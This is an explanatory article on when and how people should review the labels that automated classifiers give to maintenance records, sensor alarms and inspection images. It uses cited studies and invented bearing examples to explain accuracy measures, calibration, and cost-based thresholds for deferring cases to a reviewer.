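# Human review of automated classifiers in maintenance: workload, reclassification and accuracy

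## What maintenance classifiers decide and where people check them

Maintenance produces more records, sensor readings and photographs than engineers can read, so many organisations use classifiers to sort them. A classifier is a model that gives each case one label from a fixed set. The case can be a work record, a stretch of sensor data, an alarm or an inspection image, and the label can be a fault type, a machine part or "healthy". Some of the labels will be wrong. A person reviews a case by checking it before anyone acts on its label or archives the case as final. A person reclassifies a case by replacing its existing label.

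### Three jobs for a classifier

One job of maintenance classifiers is to tag free-text work records. Technicians describe their work in a few sentences and often leave the coded fields blank or fill them in imprecisely. In *Wind Turbine Maintenance Log Labelling Framework*, Malyi, Shek and colleagues (2026) ran a language model over 16,316 such records from 280 wind turbines. In one record, a technician had replaced worn pads on the main brake disc of the drive train, but the system field held "Hydraulic Systems" and the action field was empty. The model's proposed labels were the drive-train brake for the system, "replace brake pads" for the action, and worn or heat-damaged pads for the failure mode (how the part failed).

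Maintenance reports are often unclear. In *On the Difficulties of Using Machine Learning on Industrial Texts*, Özgöbek, Selvig and colleagues (2018) tried to fill in missing failure codes from 4,968 reports on a North Sea oil and gas vessel. The reports fell into 40 code groups of very unequal size. They were full of misspellings and unexplained abbreviations, and 13% mixed languages.

Classifiers also diagnose faults from vibration or from process data such as temperature, pressure and flow. A rolling bearing with a damaged ring vibrates at characteristic frequencies, which a classifier can learn to recognise. The classes in *BearLLM* (2024), a framework for managing bearing health, are typical: normal, outer ring fault, inner ring fault and ball fault.

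Classifiers also sort inspection images. A drone might photograph a wind turbine's blades, and the classifier would label the blade in each picture as sound, eroded or cracked.

### One case from sensor to archive

*Rethinking Maintenance Terminology for an Industry 4.0 Future* (Hodkiewicz, Lukens and colleagues, 2021) gives an example, based on industry data, of a technician checking a model's output. A predictive model uses vibration and temperature readings from a pump and flags a bearing fault. A technician inspects the pump to confirm the fault and work out how big the job is before anyone replaces the bearing. The work order, the record that authorises and documents the job, passes through six stages in which staff identify, plan, schedule, execute, complete and analyse the work.

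The first chance to catch a wrong label comes before anyone acts on it. According to *Agent-based Condition Monitoring Assistance with Multimodal Industrial Database Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Löwenmark, Strömbergsson et al., 2025), analysts in the process industry usually set threshold rules for each component, and the monitoring system raises an alarm when a reading crosses a threshold. An analyst then usually examines the signal before a technician visits the machine, and writes a work order if the fault has developed far enough. Nuclear plants have an equivalent step, called screening, for written requests, of which each plant generates thousands a year. *Scalable Methods to Automate Manual Work Management Activities Using Artificial Intelligence* (Al Rashdan, Giraud et al., 2024) lists screening as the first phase of handling these requests, followed by scoping, planning, scheduling,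 execution and documentation.

After the repair, the technician who removed the bearing knows its condition and can correct the label on the work order. This check takes little effort, but it covers only the cases that led to a job. Nobody opens a pump that the classifier labelled healthy, so a missed fault stays hidden until the next inspection or a breakdown.

The last chance to check a label comes when somebody cleans the archive, perhaps years later. By then the reviewer can no longer settle the question by examining the machine and has only the text. Malyi and colleagues worked through nine years of records this way, and their workflow accepted a maintenance type that differed from the recorded one for 24.5% of them. Not every change was an improvement. In one record, a contractor had inspected some pipework and then removed corrosion from it, but the model labelled the job "inspection",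 a class its instructions reserved for checks without immediate repair.

### Counting the errors

A confusion matrix compares the classifier's labels with the true state of each case. The figures below are invented and describe 1,000 bearings, 10 of which are faulty.

| | Labelled faulty | Labelled healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly faulty | 9 | 1 (missed fault) | 10 |
| Truly healthy | 41 (false alarms) | 949 | 990 |
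| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is the share of all labels that are right, which here is (9 + 949) / 1,000, or 95.8%. A model that calls every bearing healthy would score higher, because it would be right for 990 of the 1,000 bearings (99%), but it would not find a single fault. Özgöbek and colleagues warn of the same problem with classes that make up 1% of the data. Most maintenance faults are rare, so overall accuracy mostly measures how well a classifier recognises healthy machines.

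Two other measures leave the 949 easy cases out:

- Precision is the share of "faulty" labels that are right: 9 / 50, or 18%.
- Recall is the share of real faults that the classifier found: 9 / 10, or 90%.

The F1 score combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 0.30 here. The model that classifies everything as healthy has a recall of zero.

Löwenmark and colleagues describe industrial vibration monitoring as having high recall but low precision. They put the share of informative alarms below 20% but give no source for that figure. If it is right, an analyst opens at least five alarms for each informative one.

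With more than two classes, the matrix has a row and a column for each class, and each class has its own F1 score. A macro average counts all classes equally. A weighted average counts each class by its share of the cases, so it can be high even when a rare class has a low score. *A Comparative Benchmark of Large Language Models for Labelling Wind Turbine Maintenance* (Malyi, Shek and colleagues, 2025) calculates F1 scores by comparing each language model's labels with those of a chosen benchmark model. These scores measure agreement between models, which can both give the same wrong label.

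### What happens to the labels afterwards

Labels on archived work orders still affect maintenance planning after the repair. Engineers use them to calculate failure rates, and planners use those rates to set maintenance intervals, stock spare parts and budget for labour.

In *KPI Extraction from Maintenance Work Orders*, Lutz, Schäfermeier and colleagues (2023) calculate the failure rate of a fictitious turbine. They treat every corrective job, meaning one that fixes a defect, as a failure. The turbine's four corrective jobs came at intervals of 90, 24, 19 and 47 days. The mean time between failures is the sum of the intervals divided by the number of failures, 180 / 4 = 45 days, and the failure rate is its inverse, about 8.1 a year. If a classifier filed the third job, a repaired connector cable, as preventive, the last two intervals would merge into one of 66 days. The mean would rise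 to 60 days, and the failure rate would fall by a quarter, to about 6.1 a year.

The same paper tests three ways of labelling 3,896 real work orders from 40 offshore turbines. In the first, experts labelled every work order by hand according to a German technical guideline. In the second, the team trained several text classifiers on the expert labels. The best was a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, trained with extra copies of records from the rare classes. The third used Nestor, a tool that picks out the most relevant terms in an archive so that a person can tag terms instead of whole records. Four rules, meant to exclude phrases such as "no failure detected", then selected the work orders that counted as failures.

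| Method | Labelling time (hours) | Failures per turbine a year |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 231 | 8.85 |
| Text classifier | 231, once, for the training labels | 8.21 |
| Nestor with rules | 28 | 6.89 |

The classifier had an accuracy of 85%, a weighted F1 of 0.85 and a macro F1 of 0.75. The macro F1 was lower largely because the classifier had an F1 of 0.43 on records whose maintenance type the experts could not resolve, which made up 4% of the cases. Its F1 on corrective jobs, which made up 61% of the cases, was 0.90.

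The classifier got 15% of its labels wrong, but the failure rate calculated from them was within about 7% of the rate from the experts' labels. The rate depends on the number of corrective jobs, so missed corrective jobs and preventive jobs wrongly labelled corrective can largely cancel out. Errors that all go in the same direction do not cancel out, and Nestor with its rules gave a rate about 22% too low. For this wind farm of 40 turbines, that is the difference between roughly 354 and 276 corrective jobs a year, so a planner who staffed for the lower number would have too few people.

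Lutz and colleagues still consider the Nestor figure useful as a rough estimate because it took 88% less time. Walgern (2025), in *Field-data based reliability modelling of wind turbine subsystems*, interprets the same result more critically, calling the method's indicators unreliable and adding that the study covers a single wind farm. Walgern's interpretation seems safer for setting maintenance intervals. A 22% error might be tolerable in a first look at an unfamiliar fleet, but measuring that error requires the expert labels that the method is supposed to replace.

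Figures based on expert labels are also uncertain. In *Impact of using text classifiers for standardising maintenance data of wind turbines* (2024), Walgern, Beckh and colleagues compared failure rates from manual and automatic labels and found uncertainty in both. Their classifiers did well on particular datasets but did not work reliably on data from other wind farms. In their 2025 benchmark, Malyi and colleagues cite a case in which two expert organisations labelled the same data and some of the resulting subsystem failure rates differed by more than 300%.

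### Confidence, coverage and review rate

Most classifiers attach a confidence score to each label, an estimate of how likely the label is to be right. The score is useful for planning reviews only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the labels scored at 90% are right. A manager can then expect about 20 errors among 200 such labels before anyone checks them. An uncalibrated score may still rank cases sensibly, with the doubtful ones at the bottom, but a manager can't use it to estimate the number of errors.

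Language models often state their own confidence, but this is a weaker signal than a calibrated probability. Malyi and colleagues found in 2025 that calibration varied widely between models. In the 2026 project, the model rated its confidence in each answer as High, Medium or Low, but according to the paper these ratings are not calibrated probabilities. The workflow accepted a label only if the rating was High and the model had not flagged the case for human review.

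An author then checked 800 records against their source text. Where the workflow had changed the maintenance type from one named class to another, he approved 113 of 174 new labels (65%), although all 174 had the top rating. Where the model had kept the old type, he approved 99%, but that test was easier because an old label passed unless the text contradicted it. These are one person's judgements, but the one-in-three rejection rate for changed labels makes a top rating a poor reason to skip review.

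Coverage is the share of cases that the classifier decides without review, and the review rate is the remaining share, which goes to a person. Deferral means passing a case to a person instead of deciding it. A stricter confidence threshold lowers coverage and raises the review rate. If the confidence scores are reasonably reliable, it also leaves fewer errors among the cases that the classifier decides alone.

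Records that a classifier defers need a person to review them. Malyi and colleagues accepted failure-mode labels for 71.5% of the records, marked 7.4% as not applicable and stored the other 21.1% as "not enough information". Nobody reviewed these unresolved records during the run. The author later checked 169 of them and judged that 90 should have had a different outcome. Often the text supported at least a broad description of the fault or showed that there had been no fault.

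### Checking everything, nothing or a selection

Reviewing every case gives the reviewer a chance to correct every error, but it takes many hours and removes much of the reason for having a classifier. The experts in the wind-farm study spent about three and a half minutes on each work order, including the time to label the component. Hodkiewicz and colleagues write that large organisations handle as many as 10,000 work orders a month. At the same pace, reviewing that many would take nearly 600 hours a month, or about four people working full-time.

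Skipping human review takes no time but leaves all the classifier's errors uncorrected. In the bearing example, 41 healthy machines stay labelled as faulty and one faulty machine keeps running.

Selective review lies between the two. Suppose a person checks only the 50 bearings labelled faulty. The review rate is 5% and coverage is 95%. A reviewer who makes no mistakes will correct all 41 false alarms, raising joint accuracy from 95.8% to 99.9%. Joint accuracy is the share of all final labels, whether from the classifier or the reviewer, that are right.

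The one remaining error, the missed fault, may well be the most expensive of the 42. It is among the 950 bearings that nobody reviewed. Reviewing another 50 of these at random would have about a 5% chance of finding it. Reviewing the 50 that the classifier labelled healthy with the lowest confidence would probably do better, provided that its confidence is lower when it is wrong. Anyone who sets up selective review therefore has to decide which cases a person should see and how many, and estimate how much the review improves the final labels.

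## When a review is worth its cost

A review is worthwhile when it costs less than the errors it is likely to prevent. For a machine that may have a fault, this depends on the probability p that the fault is real, the cost R of a review, the cost M of a missed fault and the cost F of a false alarm. The classifier supplies p, and the organisation has to estimate the three costs, mostly from its own records.

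### What goes into R, F and M

Reviewer time is the easiest cost to measure. A manager can time a sample of reviews and multiply the average by the reviewer's hourly cost, including overheads. The wind-farm experts spent three and a half minutes on each work order, which would cost 3.50 at 60 an hour. An analyst who compares months of vibration spectra might need most of an hour.

Review also causes a delay, which can be measured from the time stamps on the alarm and the decision. The delay does no harm if the machine is healthy and keeps running, but a faulty machine may break down before the decision. The expected cost of the delay per case is the share of reviewed machines that are faulty, times the chance that a faulty one breaks down during the delay, times the cost of a breakdown.

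F is the cost of an unnecessary inspection or part replacement. Work orders that began with an alarm and ended with "no fault found" show the labour, the parts and any production lost while the machine was open. These work orders may not include every false alarm, because a technician who has opened a machine may replace a working part as a precaution and record it as an ordinary replacement. Examining a sample of removed parts would show how often this happens.

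M, the cost of a missed fault, is the hardest to estimate. A good starting point is the difference in cost between breakdown jobs and planned jobs on the same component, counting labour, parts and the production lost during downtime. Only the difference counts, because a faulty part needs a repair either way. Some missed faults are found at the next routine inspection, so the planner multiplies the difference by the share that end in a breakdown. A few very expensive failures can make up most of the total, so the right figure to use is the average rather than the median, although an average of a dozen breakdowns is still rough. Injuries can't be included in this calculation, which is one reason some cases need human review whatever the result.

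Wrong labels in an archive may also have to be reclassified later, which adds to their cost. The edit history of the coded fields shows how many labels people change after a job closes, and a timed sample shows how long each change takes. This cost is part of M and F. It rarely justifies an early review by itself, and the better reason to check early is that planners use the labels in the meantime. Suppose that checking a label costs 3.50 today and correcting it in two years costs 7, because somebody has to reread the record. If someone eventually corrects every wrong label, the early check saves money on reclassification only for labels that are more likely wrong than right.

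The table builds up an invented example for one type of bearing, in any currency.

| Cost | Components | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Review (R) | 40 minutes of an analyst's time at 60 an hour (40); delay, if one reviewed bearing in ten is faulty and 1% of faulty bearings break down during the wait (10) | 50 |
| False alarm (F) | Four hours of a technician's time at 60 an hour (240); a bearing that the machine did not need (260) | 500 |
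| Missed fault (M) | A breakdown that costs 10,000 more than a planned replacement; half of all missed faults end in one | 5,000 |

### The band in which a review pays

The organisation can leave a bearing running, replace it, or ask a reviewer. Right decisions count as free, since the costs above are all extras. If the reviewer never makes a mistake, the expected costs are:

- leave it running: p × M
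- replace it: (1 − p) × F
- review it: R

A review is cheaper than leaving the bearing alone when R < pM, which means p is above R/M. It is cheaper than replacing the bearing when R < (1 − p)F, which means p is below 1 − R/F. In the example, the lower threshold is 50/5,000 = 0.01 and the upper one is 1 − 50/500 = 0.90. A bearing with a fault probability under 1% keeps running, one with a probability above 90% goes straight to a technician, and a reviewer sees everything in between.

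The thresholds lie at different distances from the ends of the scale because a missed fault costs more than a false alarm. A missed fault costs as much as 100 reviews, so a review is justified when the chance of missing a fault is at least 1 in 100. A false alarm costs as much as ten reviews, so the chance of one must be at least 1 in 10.

If R is above about 455, a review isn't worthwhile at any value of p, because even a perfect review can't save more than that. Without a reviewer, the organisation would start replacing bearings at the point where pM equals (1 − p)F, which is p = F/(M + F), or about 0.09. The expected cost of deciding without a review is highest at this point, where it is MF/(M + F), or about 455, for both choices.

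The most valuable bearings to review are therefore those with a fault probability of about 9%, where a review saves 405 after subtracting its own cost. At a probability of 50% it saves only 200, because replacing the bearing without a review would have cost just 250. The common advice, however, is to review the cases nearest 50%. Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, derive that advice from a model in which the value of a review is the smaller of p and 1 − p. Their result is correct when both errors cost the same, but they deliberately leave unequal costs aside, which few maintenance teams can do.

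In the earlier confusion matrix of 1,000 bearings, the 50 labelled faulty have an average fault probability of 18%, well inside the band. Replacing all 50 without review would waste 500 on each of the 41 healthy ones, or 20,500 in total. Reviewing all 50 would cost 2,500 and avoid that waste if the reviewer made no mistakes. The other 950 bearings contain one fault. Reviewing them all would cost 47,500 to prevent a loss of 5,000, so the only ones worth reviewing are those, if any, with an individual fault probability above 1%.

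### When the reviewer makes mistakes

Suppose now that the reviewer misses 10% of faults and calls 5% of healthy bearings faulty. Each review costs 50 plus the expected cost of the reviewer's own errors:

50 + p × 0.10 × 5,000 + (1 − p) × 0.05 × 500 = 75 + 475p

A review is cheaper than leaving the bearing alone when 75 + 475p < 5,000p, so when p is above 75/4,525, or about 0.017. It is cheaper than replacing the bearing when 75 + 475p < 500(1 − p), so when p is below 425/975, or about 0.44. For a reviewer who misses a share a of faults and raises false alarms on a share b of healthy items, the general formulas are:

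- lower threshold: (R + bF) / ((1 − a)M + bF)
- upper threshold: ((1 − b)F − R) / ((1 − b)F + aM)

With a and b at zero, these become R/M and 1 − R/F again.

The lower threshold has hardly moved, but the upper one has dropped from 0.90 to 0.44. A bearing with a 60% fault probability shows why. Replacing it without review has an expected cost of 0.4 × 500 = 200. Reviewing it has an expected cost of 360, made up of 50 for the review, 10 for unnecessary replacements and 300 for real faults that the reviewer wrongly dismisses.

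Bayes' rule leads to the same conclusion. If the reviewer declares this bearing healthy, the probability of a fault falls from 60% to 0.06/(0.06 + 0.38), or about 14%. That is still above the 9% at which replacement becomes cheaper. A manager who trusted the numbers would replace the bearing whatever the reviewer decided, so the 50 spent on the review would be wasted.

Reviewer errors also reduce the maximum value of a review from MF/(M + F) to (1 − a − b) × MF/(M + F). In the example, the reduced maximum is 85% of 455, or about 386.

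The calculation assumes that the reviewer's error rates are the same for every bearing. Reviewers probably do worse on ambiguous signals, which are the ones the rule sends them. If so, the true band is narrower than 0.017 to 0.44, and using error rates from a mix of ordinary cases would make reviews look more useful than they are. The calculation should instead use error rates from cases inside the band.

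### Chow's rule and later versions

The rule comes from research on machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957) treated character recognition as a decision problem in which a designer weights the consequences of each decision and the machine minimises the expected cost. The machine could also reject an ambiguous character. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) describes the optimal rejection rule and the general relation between error and rejection rates.

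In its usual form, Chow's rule gives every error a cost of 1 and every rejection a cost of c. The machine assigns the most probable class if its probability is above 1 − c and otherwise rejects the case. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of c = 0.2, where the machine assigns "positive" if the probability of that class is above 0.8 and "negative" if it is below 0.2. Chow's rule is the bearing rule with M = F = 1 and R = c. The limit MF/(M + F) is then one half, so rejecting a case is never worthwhile if c is above one half.

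According to the same paper, the rule does not require an exact probability. If p is above 0.8, it makes no difference whether it is 0.88 or 0.96. A classifier for bearings can therefore be imprecise about most cases, but it has to be accurate near its thresholds, the lower of which is 1%. It is difficult to verify that a classifier can tell a 0.5% risk from a 2% risk, because even 1,000 bearings with a true risk of 1% contain only about ten faults.

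Later versions allow the two errors to have different costs. Hu (2011), in *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?*, derives thresholds from a full table of costs and obtains the ratios R/M and R/F as a special case. Hu credits the upper limit on R to Pietraszek, who wrote *Optimizing Abstaining Classifiers using ROC Analysis* (2005). Hu's general formula also lets the cost of rejecting a case depend on its true class, so it can account for a reviewer who makes mistakes. Reviewing a faulty bearing costs 50 + 500 = 550 on average, and reviewing a healthy one costs 50 + 25 = 75. With these costs, the formula again gives thresholds of 0.017 and 0.44. An organisation could treat the cost of delay in the same way, since it arises only for faulty machines.

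A recent statement of the two-threshold rule comes from medical diagnosis. Cui, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning*, prove a lemma that, in the notation used here, sets the thresholds at:

- lower threshold: the smaller of R/M and F/(M + F)
- upper threshold: the larger of 1 − R/F and F/(M + F)

The second term in each line applies when reviews are too expensive. If R exceeds MF/(M + F), both thresholds equal F/(M + F) and the system decides every case alone. If a review costs 1, a false positive 5 and a false negative 20, the lemma gives thresholds of 0.05 and 0.80. The lemma assumes calibrated probabilities and a reviewer who makes no errors. For the bearings, it would give an upper threshold of 0.90, about twice the right value for the fallible reviewer.

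The same researchers also set thresholds without the formula, in a simulated clinic based on 918 heart-disease records. They chose the pair of thresholds with the lowest total cost on one part of the data and applied it to another part. When a review cost 1, the average review rate was 28–43% with a false-positive cost of 4, 48–60% with a cost of 8 and 60–71% with a cost of 12. Maintenance teams would probably see lower rates at the same costs, because 55% of these patients had heart disease, whereas most machines are healthy.

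A maintenance team could run the same search on old alarms whose outcomes it knows. It would not need calibrated probabilities, but it would need many faults. In a set of 1,000 bearings with ten faults, a single fault that falls just below the lower threshold adds 5,000 to the total, as much as 100 reviews, so the search could fit the thresholds to one or two unusual machines. With so few faults, it is probably safer to start with the formula and use the search to check it.

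### More than two classes

With more than two classes, some confusions cost more than others, but Chow's cost model still applies. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (2023) states it in a general form, in which the classifier abstains when the expected cost of its decision exceeds the cost of rejecting the case. To calculate that expected cost, an organisation needs a matrix of costs for each combination of true state and accepted label. The matrix below, again invented, adds a lubrication problem to the bearing example.

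| True state | Label "healthy" | Label "lubrication" | Label "ring fault" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0 | 100 | 500 |
| Lubrication problem | 1,500 | 0 | 400 |
| Ring fault | 5,000 | 4,000 | 0 |

Greasing a healthy bearing costs little, but if the bearing has a cracked ring, greasing it costs almost as much as ignoring the crack, which keeps growing either way.

The expected cost of a label is the sum of the entries in its column, each multiplied by the probability of that true state. The system finds the label with the lowest expected cost and requests a review if that cost is greater than R.

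Suppose one bearing has a 90% probability of a lubrication problem, a 5% probability of a ring fault and a 5% probability of being healthy. The label with the lowest expected cost is "lubrication", at 0.05 × 100 + 0.05 × 4,000 = 205. This is more than 50, so a reviewer should see the case despite the 90% confidence. A second bearing has a 70% probability of a lubrication problem and a 30% probability of being healthy. Labelling it "lubrication" has an expected cost of 0.3 × 100 = 30, so the system can accept the label. If the system used a single confidence threshold for all labels, it would get at least one of these cases wrong.

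If the reviewer can make mistakes, R increases further by the expected cost of those mistakes. Estimating that cost requires a confusion matrix for the reviewer, with a row for every class.

The 40 code groups in the North Sea reports would need 40 × 39 = 1,560 costs, one for each way of mistaking one group for another. Most are not worth estimating individually. Confusing two labels that lead to the same job on the same machine costs almost nothing, so engineers can group labels by the action they trigger and estimate costs between those groups. A simpler alternative is to set a separate threshold for each class. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) recommends this because Chow's rule is not optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors.

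Hu describes another variant, class-selective rejection, in which the system sends the reviewer the case with a short list of the classes it could not tell apart. A reviewer who reads "lubrication or ring fault" knows which signs to look for, so the review might be shorter and R lower.

None of these versions protects against a fault the classifier has never seen. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, distinguish ambiguity rejection, for cases where the model cannot tell the classes apart, from novelty rejection, for cases unlike anything in the training data. They give broken sensors as one source of novel cases. The cost rule deals with ambiguity. It takes p as given, but a classifier may assign a very low fault probability to a reading unlike any in its training data.

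### When the cost of a missed fault is uncertain

Cost-based rules rely on figures that are usually unknown in practice, according to *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018). In maintenance the least reliable figure is M, which also varies from one machine to the next. The same bearing might be in a pump that has a standby or in the only pump that feeds a production line. The table keeps R at 50 and F at 500 and changes M by a factor of ten in each direction.

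| Cost of a missed fault (M) | Review band, perfect reviewer | Review band, reviewer who misses 10% of faults and raises false alarms on 5% of healthy bearings |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.10 to 0.90 | 0.16 to 0.81 |
| 5,000 | 0.01 to 0.90 | 0.017 to 0.44 |
| 50,000 | 0.001 to 0.90 | 0.0017 to 0.078 |

If the reviewer is perfect, only the lower threshold moves, in proportion to M. The upper threshold moves too if the reviewer can make mistakes. On the most critical machine, an 8% fault probability is enough to send a technician without a review, because the reviewer misses 10% of faults and a missed fault on that machine is so expensive.

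Suppose a planner sets M at 5,000 for every machine, a review costs 50, and the reviewer is perfect. The planner then sends every bearing with a fault probability above 1% to review. If M is really 500, a bearing with a probability of 2% is reviewed for 50 to avoid an expected loss of 10. If M is really 50,000, a bearing with a probability of 0.5% keeps running without review, at an expected loss of 250. The wrong threshold wastes at most 45 per bearing in the first case and 450 in the second. Underestimating M is therefore more expensive per bearing, and it probably affects more bearings too, since most of them have very low fault probabilities.

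Assuming a high M for every machine can lead to reviews that cost more than the losses they are expected to prevent. For a machine whose true M is 5,000, a threshold of 0.001 would send bearings to a reviewer at a cost of 50 to avoid an expected loss as low as 5. These reviews would also take hours that a limited team needs for other cases.

On critical machines, a review can be riskier than replacing the part outright. If a bearing has a 30% fault probability and a true M of 50,000, a planner who believes that M is 5,000 sends it to the fallible reviewer, at an expected cost of about 1,570, compared with 350 for replacing it.

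It is better to sort machines into a few groups by the consequence of a failure and set thresholds for each group. The cost estimates can be rough because only their ratios matter. An engineer who can't price a missed fault may still be able to judge whether preventing one is worth 10, 100 or 1,000 reviews. The lower threshold for a perfect reviewer is one divided by that number.

Some methods don't use M. The 2018 paper limits the rejection rate for each of the two classes and, within those limits, maximises how well the scores rank positive cases above negative ones. The team avoids an uncomfortable estimate, but a method without costs gives no basis for treating the standby pump differently from the critical one. Any fixed threshold also implies a cost for a missed fault. If a review costs 50 and the team leaves every bearing below a 5% fault probability alone, it is acting as if a missed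 fault cost 1,000. An engineer who knows the machine can judge whether that figure is plausible.

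## Finding the cases most likely to be wrong

A team that reviews only some of its cases needs a measure of doubt that tends to be high when the label is wrong. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish two reasons for doubt, which are that a case is ambiguous or that it is unfamiliar. Several measures exist, and most respond to only one of these reasons.

### Ambiguous and unfamiliar cases

Poor lubrication and early ring damage can both raise a bearing's vibration slightly, so a reading at that stage may be consistent with either. More training data would not help with such a case, because the reading doesn't contain the information needed to tell the two conditions apart.

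A classifier trained only on bearing faults will still assign one of its bearing labels to a cracked gear tooth.

Researchers often distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the data, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from too little data or a poor model. Ambiguity is mostly aleatoric, and unfamiliarity is epistemic.

Ambiguous cases and unfamiliar cases should be reviewed differently. A reviewer who gets the same ambiguous reading as the classifier will probably have the same difficulty, so the review should add information, such as a second measurement or an inspection of the machine. A case that is unfamiliar to the classifier may be easy for an analyst who has seen the fault on other equipment.

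### Top probability and margin

Most classifiers give every class a probability. The simplest measure of doubt is the top probability, which is the highest of these, and a lower value means more doubt. Another measure is the margin, the gap between the top probability and the second highest.

Suppose one case has probabilities of 0.50, 0.48 and 0.02, and another has 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25. The top label in each case has an estimated 50% chance of being right, but the margins between the top two probabilities are 0.02 and 0.25. The top probability is the better guide to how many errors to expect. The small margin in the first case shows that the reviewer has only one serious alternative to rule out. With two classes, the two measures rank cases identically.

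Both measures detect ambiguity using probabilities the classifier already calculates. They miss every wrong label that the classifier gave a high probability.

Phung, Le and Nguyen (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Snapshot-Based Fault Diagnosis in Distribution Networks*, tested how well the top probability identifies errors in classifying faults in simulated power networks. They simulated about 9,000 faults on each of three standard test networks, or feeders, with 13, 34 and 123 nodes. Each fault had to be classified by type (one line to ground, line to line, or all three phases) from a snapshot, meaning the voltages measured by three sensors at one instant, with realistic measurement error. They classified the snapshots with LightGBM, a model that combines many decision trees, and ranked the test snapshots by its top probability.

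| | 13-node feeder | 34-node feeder | 123-node feeder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without deferral | 91.9% | 96.5% | 89.8% |
| Share of all errors in the least certain 10% | 73.8% | 100% | 61.2% |
| Deferral needed for 99% accuracy on the rest | 12.9% | 4.0% | 15.9% |

Ranking snapshots by certainty finds errors far better than chance, since a random tenth of the snapshots would contain only about 10% of the errors. On the 13-node feeder, about 60% of the least certain tenth had a wrong label. But on the 123-node feeder, deferring the least certain tenth would leave 39% of the errors uncorrected, and about 4.4% of the accepted labels would be wrong.

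An operator might get slightly worse results than those in the last row of the table. Phung and colleagues appear to have used the test snapshots to work out how much deferral was needed, whereas an operator has to set the threshold before the true answers are available. The simulated fault types were also about equally common, which is unusual in maintenance.

Most of the classifier's uncertainty in this study came from ambiguous snapshots. A fault with a high electrical resistance barely changes the voltage, so all three fault types look almost like normal operation, and sensor error hides the small differences. These high-resistance faults made up about 20% of all snapshots but 43–54% of the least certain tenth. Without measurement error, the same type of classifier was right at least 99.7% of the time on the 13-node feeder, whatever the resistance. Phung and colleagues therefore propose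 using a slower method with more data for deferred snapshots, rather than a second opinion on the same snapshot. Better sensors also raised accuracy on the 13-node feeder from 91.0% to 97.6% with one choice of sensor positions.

### Recalibrating the score

An engineer can check whether the top probabilities are calibrated by sorting labelled cases into groups by confidence and comparing each group's average confidence with its accuracy. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against average confidence, and a well-calibrated model gives a diagonal line.

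The expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of cases, with each group weighted by its size. If 100 cases have an average confidence of 95% and an accuracy of 85%, and another 100 have 60% for both, the error is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05. A classifier can have a low error without being useful. If 1% of bearings are faulty, a model that gives every bearing a 1% fault probability is perfectly calibrated, but it can't help anyone choose which to review.

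Temperature scaling is a common correction. A neural network calculates a raw score for each class, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. Temperature scaling first divides all the raw scores by one number, the temperature T. Without scaling, raw scores of 4, 1 and 0 give a top probability of 0.94. With T = 2, the scores become 2, 0.5 and 0, and the top probability drops to 0.74. An engineer chooses the T that gives the true labels of a separate set of cases the highest overall likelihood.

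The correction takes one division per class at run time, plus labelled cases to fit T. It never changes a label, because the order of the classes stays the same. With two classes it doesn't change the ranking of the cases either, so a team that reviews the 50 most doubtful cases would review the same 50. With more classes, a few cases may swap places. Recalibration matters more for the cost rule, which compares the probability itself with thresholds such as 0.01 and 0.90.

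A single temperature T corrects overconfidence on average. It can't correct a classifier that is overconfident about ring faults and underconfident about lubrication problems. It also reflects only the kinds of case in the data used to fit it. An unfamiliar case with a very high raw score will still get a high probability.

*UBMF* (Lian, Li and colleagues, 2025) builds calibration into training instead. Its framework learns to diagnose faults in rotating machines from as few as one to five examples of each fault, and its training penalises gaps between confidence and accuracy. Without the penalty, accuracy rose faster during training but the gap widened. Calibration error remained fairly high with so few examples, even when the penalty was used.

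They also tested rejection on four bearing datasets and one gearbox dataset where accuracy had been below 70%. A separate model, the sample selector, rejected cases whose top probability was below a threshold, and the diagnostic model classified the rest. The table gives the diagnostic model's accuracy on the cases it classified.

| Dataset | Threshold 0.7 | Threshold 0.8 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
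| IMS bearings | 74.5% | 83.6% | 87.7% |
| UO bearings | 75.2% | 82.9% | 92.9% |
| JNU bearings | 74.2% | 83.3% | 93.6% |
| PU bearings | 68.0% | 83.7% | 90.2% |
| BUAA gearbox | 73.4% | 80.5% | 93.7% |

Accuracy reached the threshold in 13 of the 15 tests and came close in the other two. This is encouraging for such difficult data, but the results omit the share of cases rejected. If a filter reached 93% accuracy by keeping only one case in 20, reviewers would still have to check the other 19. The two shortfalls also suggest some remaining overconfidence, since cases that all score above 90% should be right more than 90% of the time.

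### Disagreement between models

Another way to measure doubt is to check how much the models in an ensemble disagree. Engineers train these models separately on the same task, usually from different random starting points. The models tend to agree where the training data clearly determine the answer and disagree where the data are sparse.

A Bayesian neural network does something similar with one model. Some of its weights have a range of plausible values instead of a fixed value, and each run draws new values, so repeated runs on the same case give a spread of answers.

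Disagreement among models can distinguish unfamiliar cases from ambiguous ones, which their average probability can't do. Four models might give an average of 50% healthy and 50% faulty for two different bearings. For the first bearing, every model gives each class a probability of 50%. For the second, two models give a 99% probability that it is healthy and two give a 99% probability that it is faulty. Entropy, a measure of how evenly probability is spread over the classes, is 1 bit for the average prediction in both cases. The average entropy of the individual predictions is 1 bit for the first bearing and only 0.08 bits for the second. Subtracting this from the entropy of the average prediction gives the mutual information, which measures disagreement. It is 0 bits for the first bearing, where every prediction is evenly split, and 0.92 bits for the second, where the predictions conflict.

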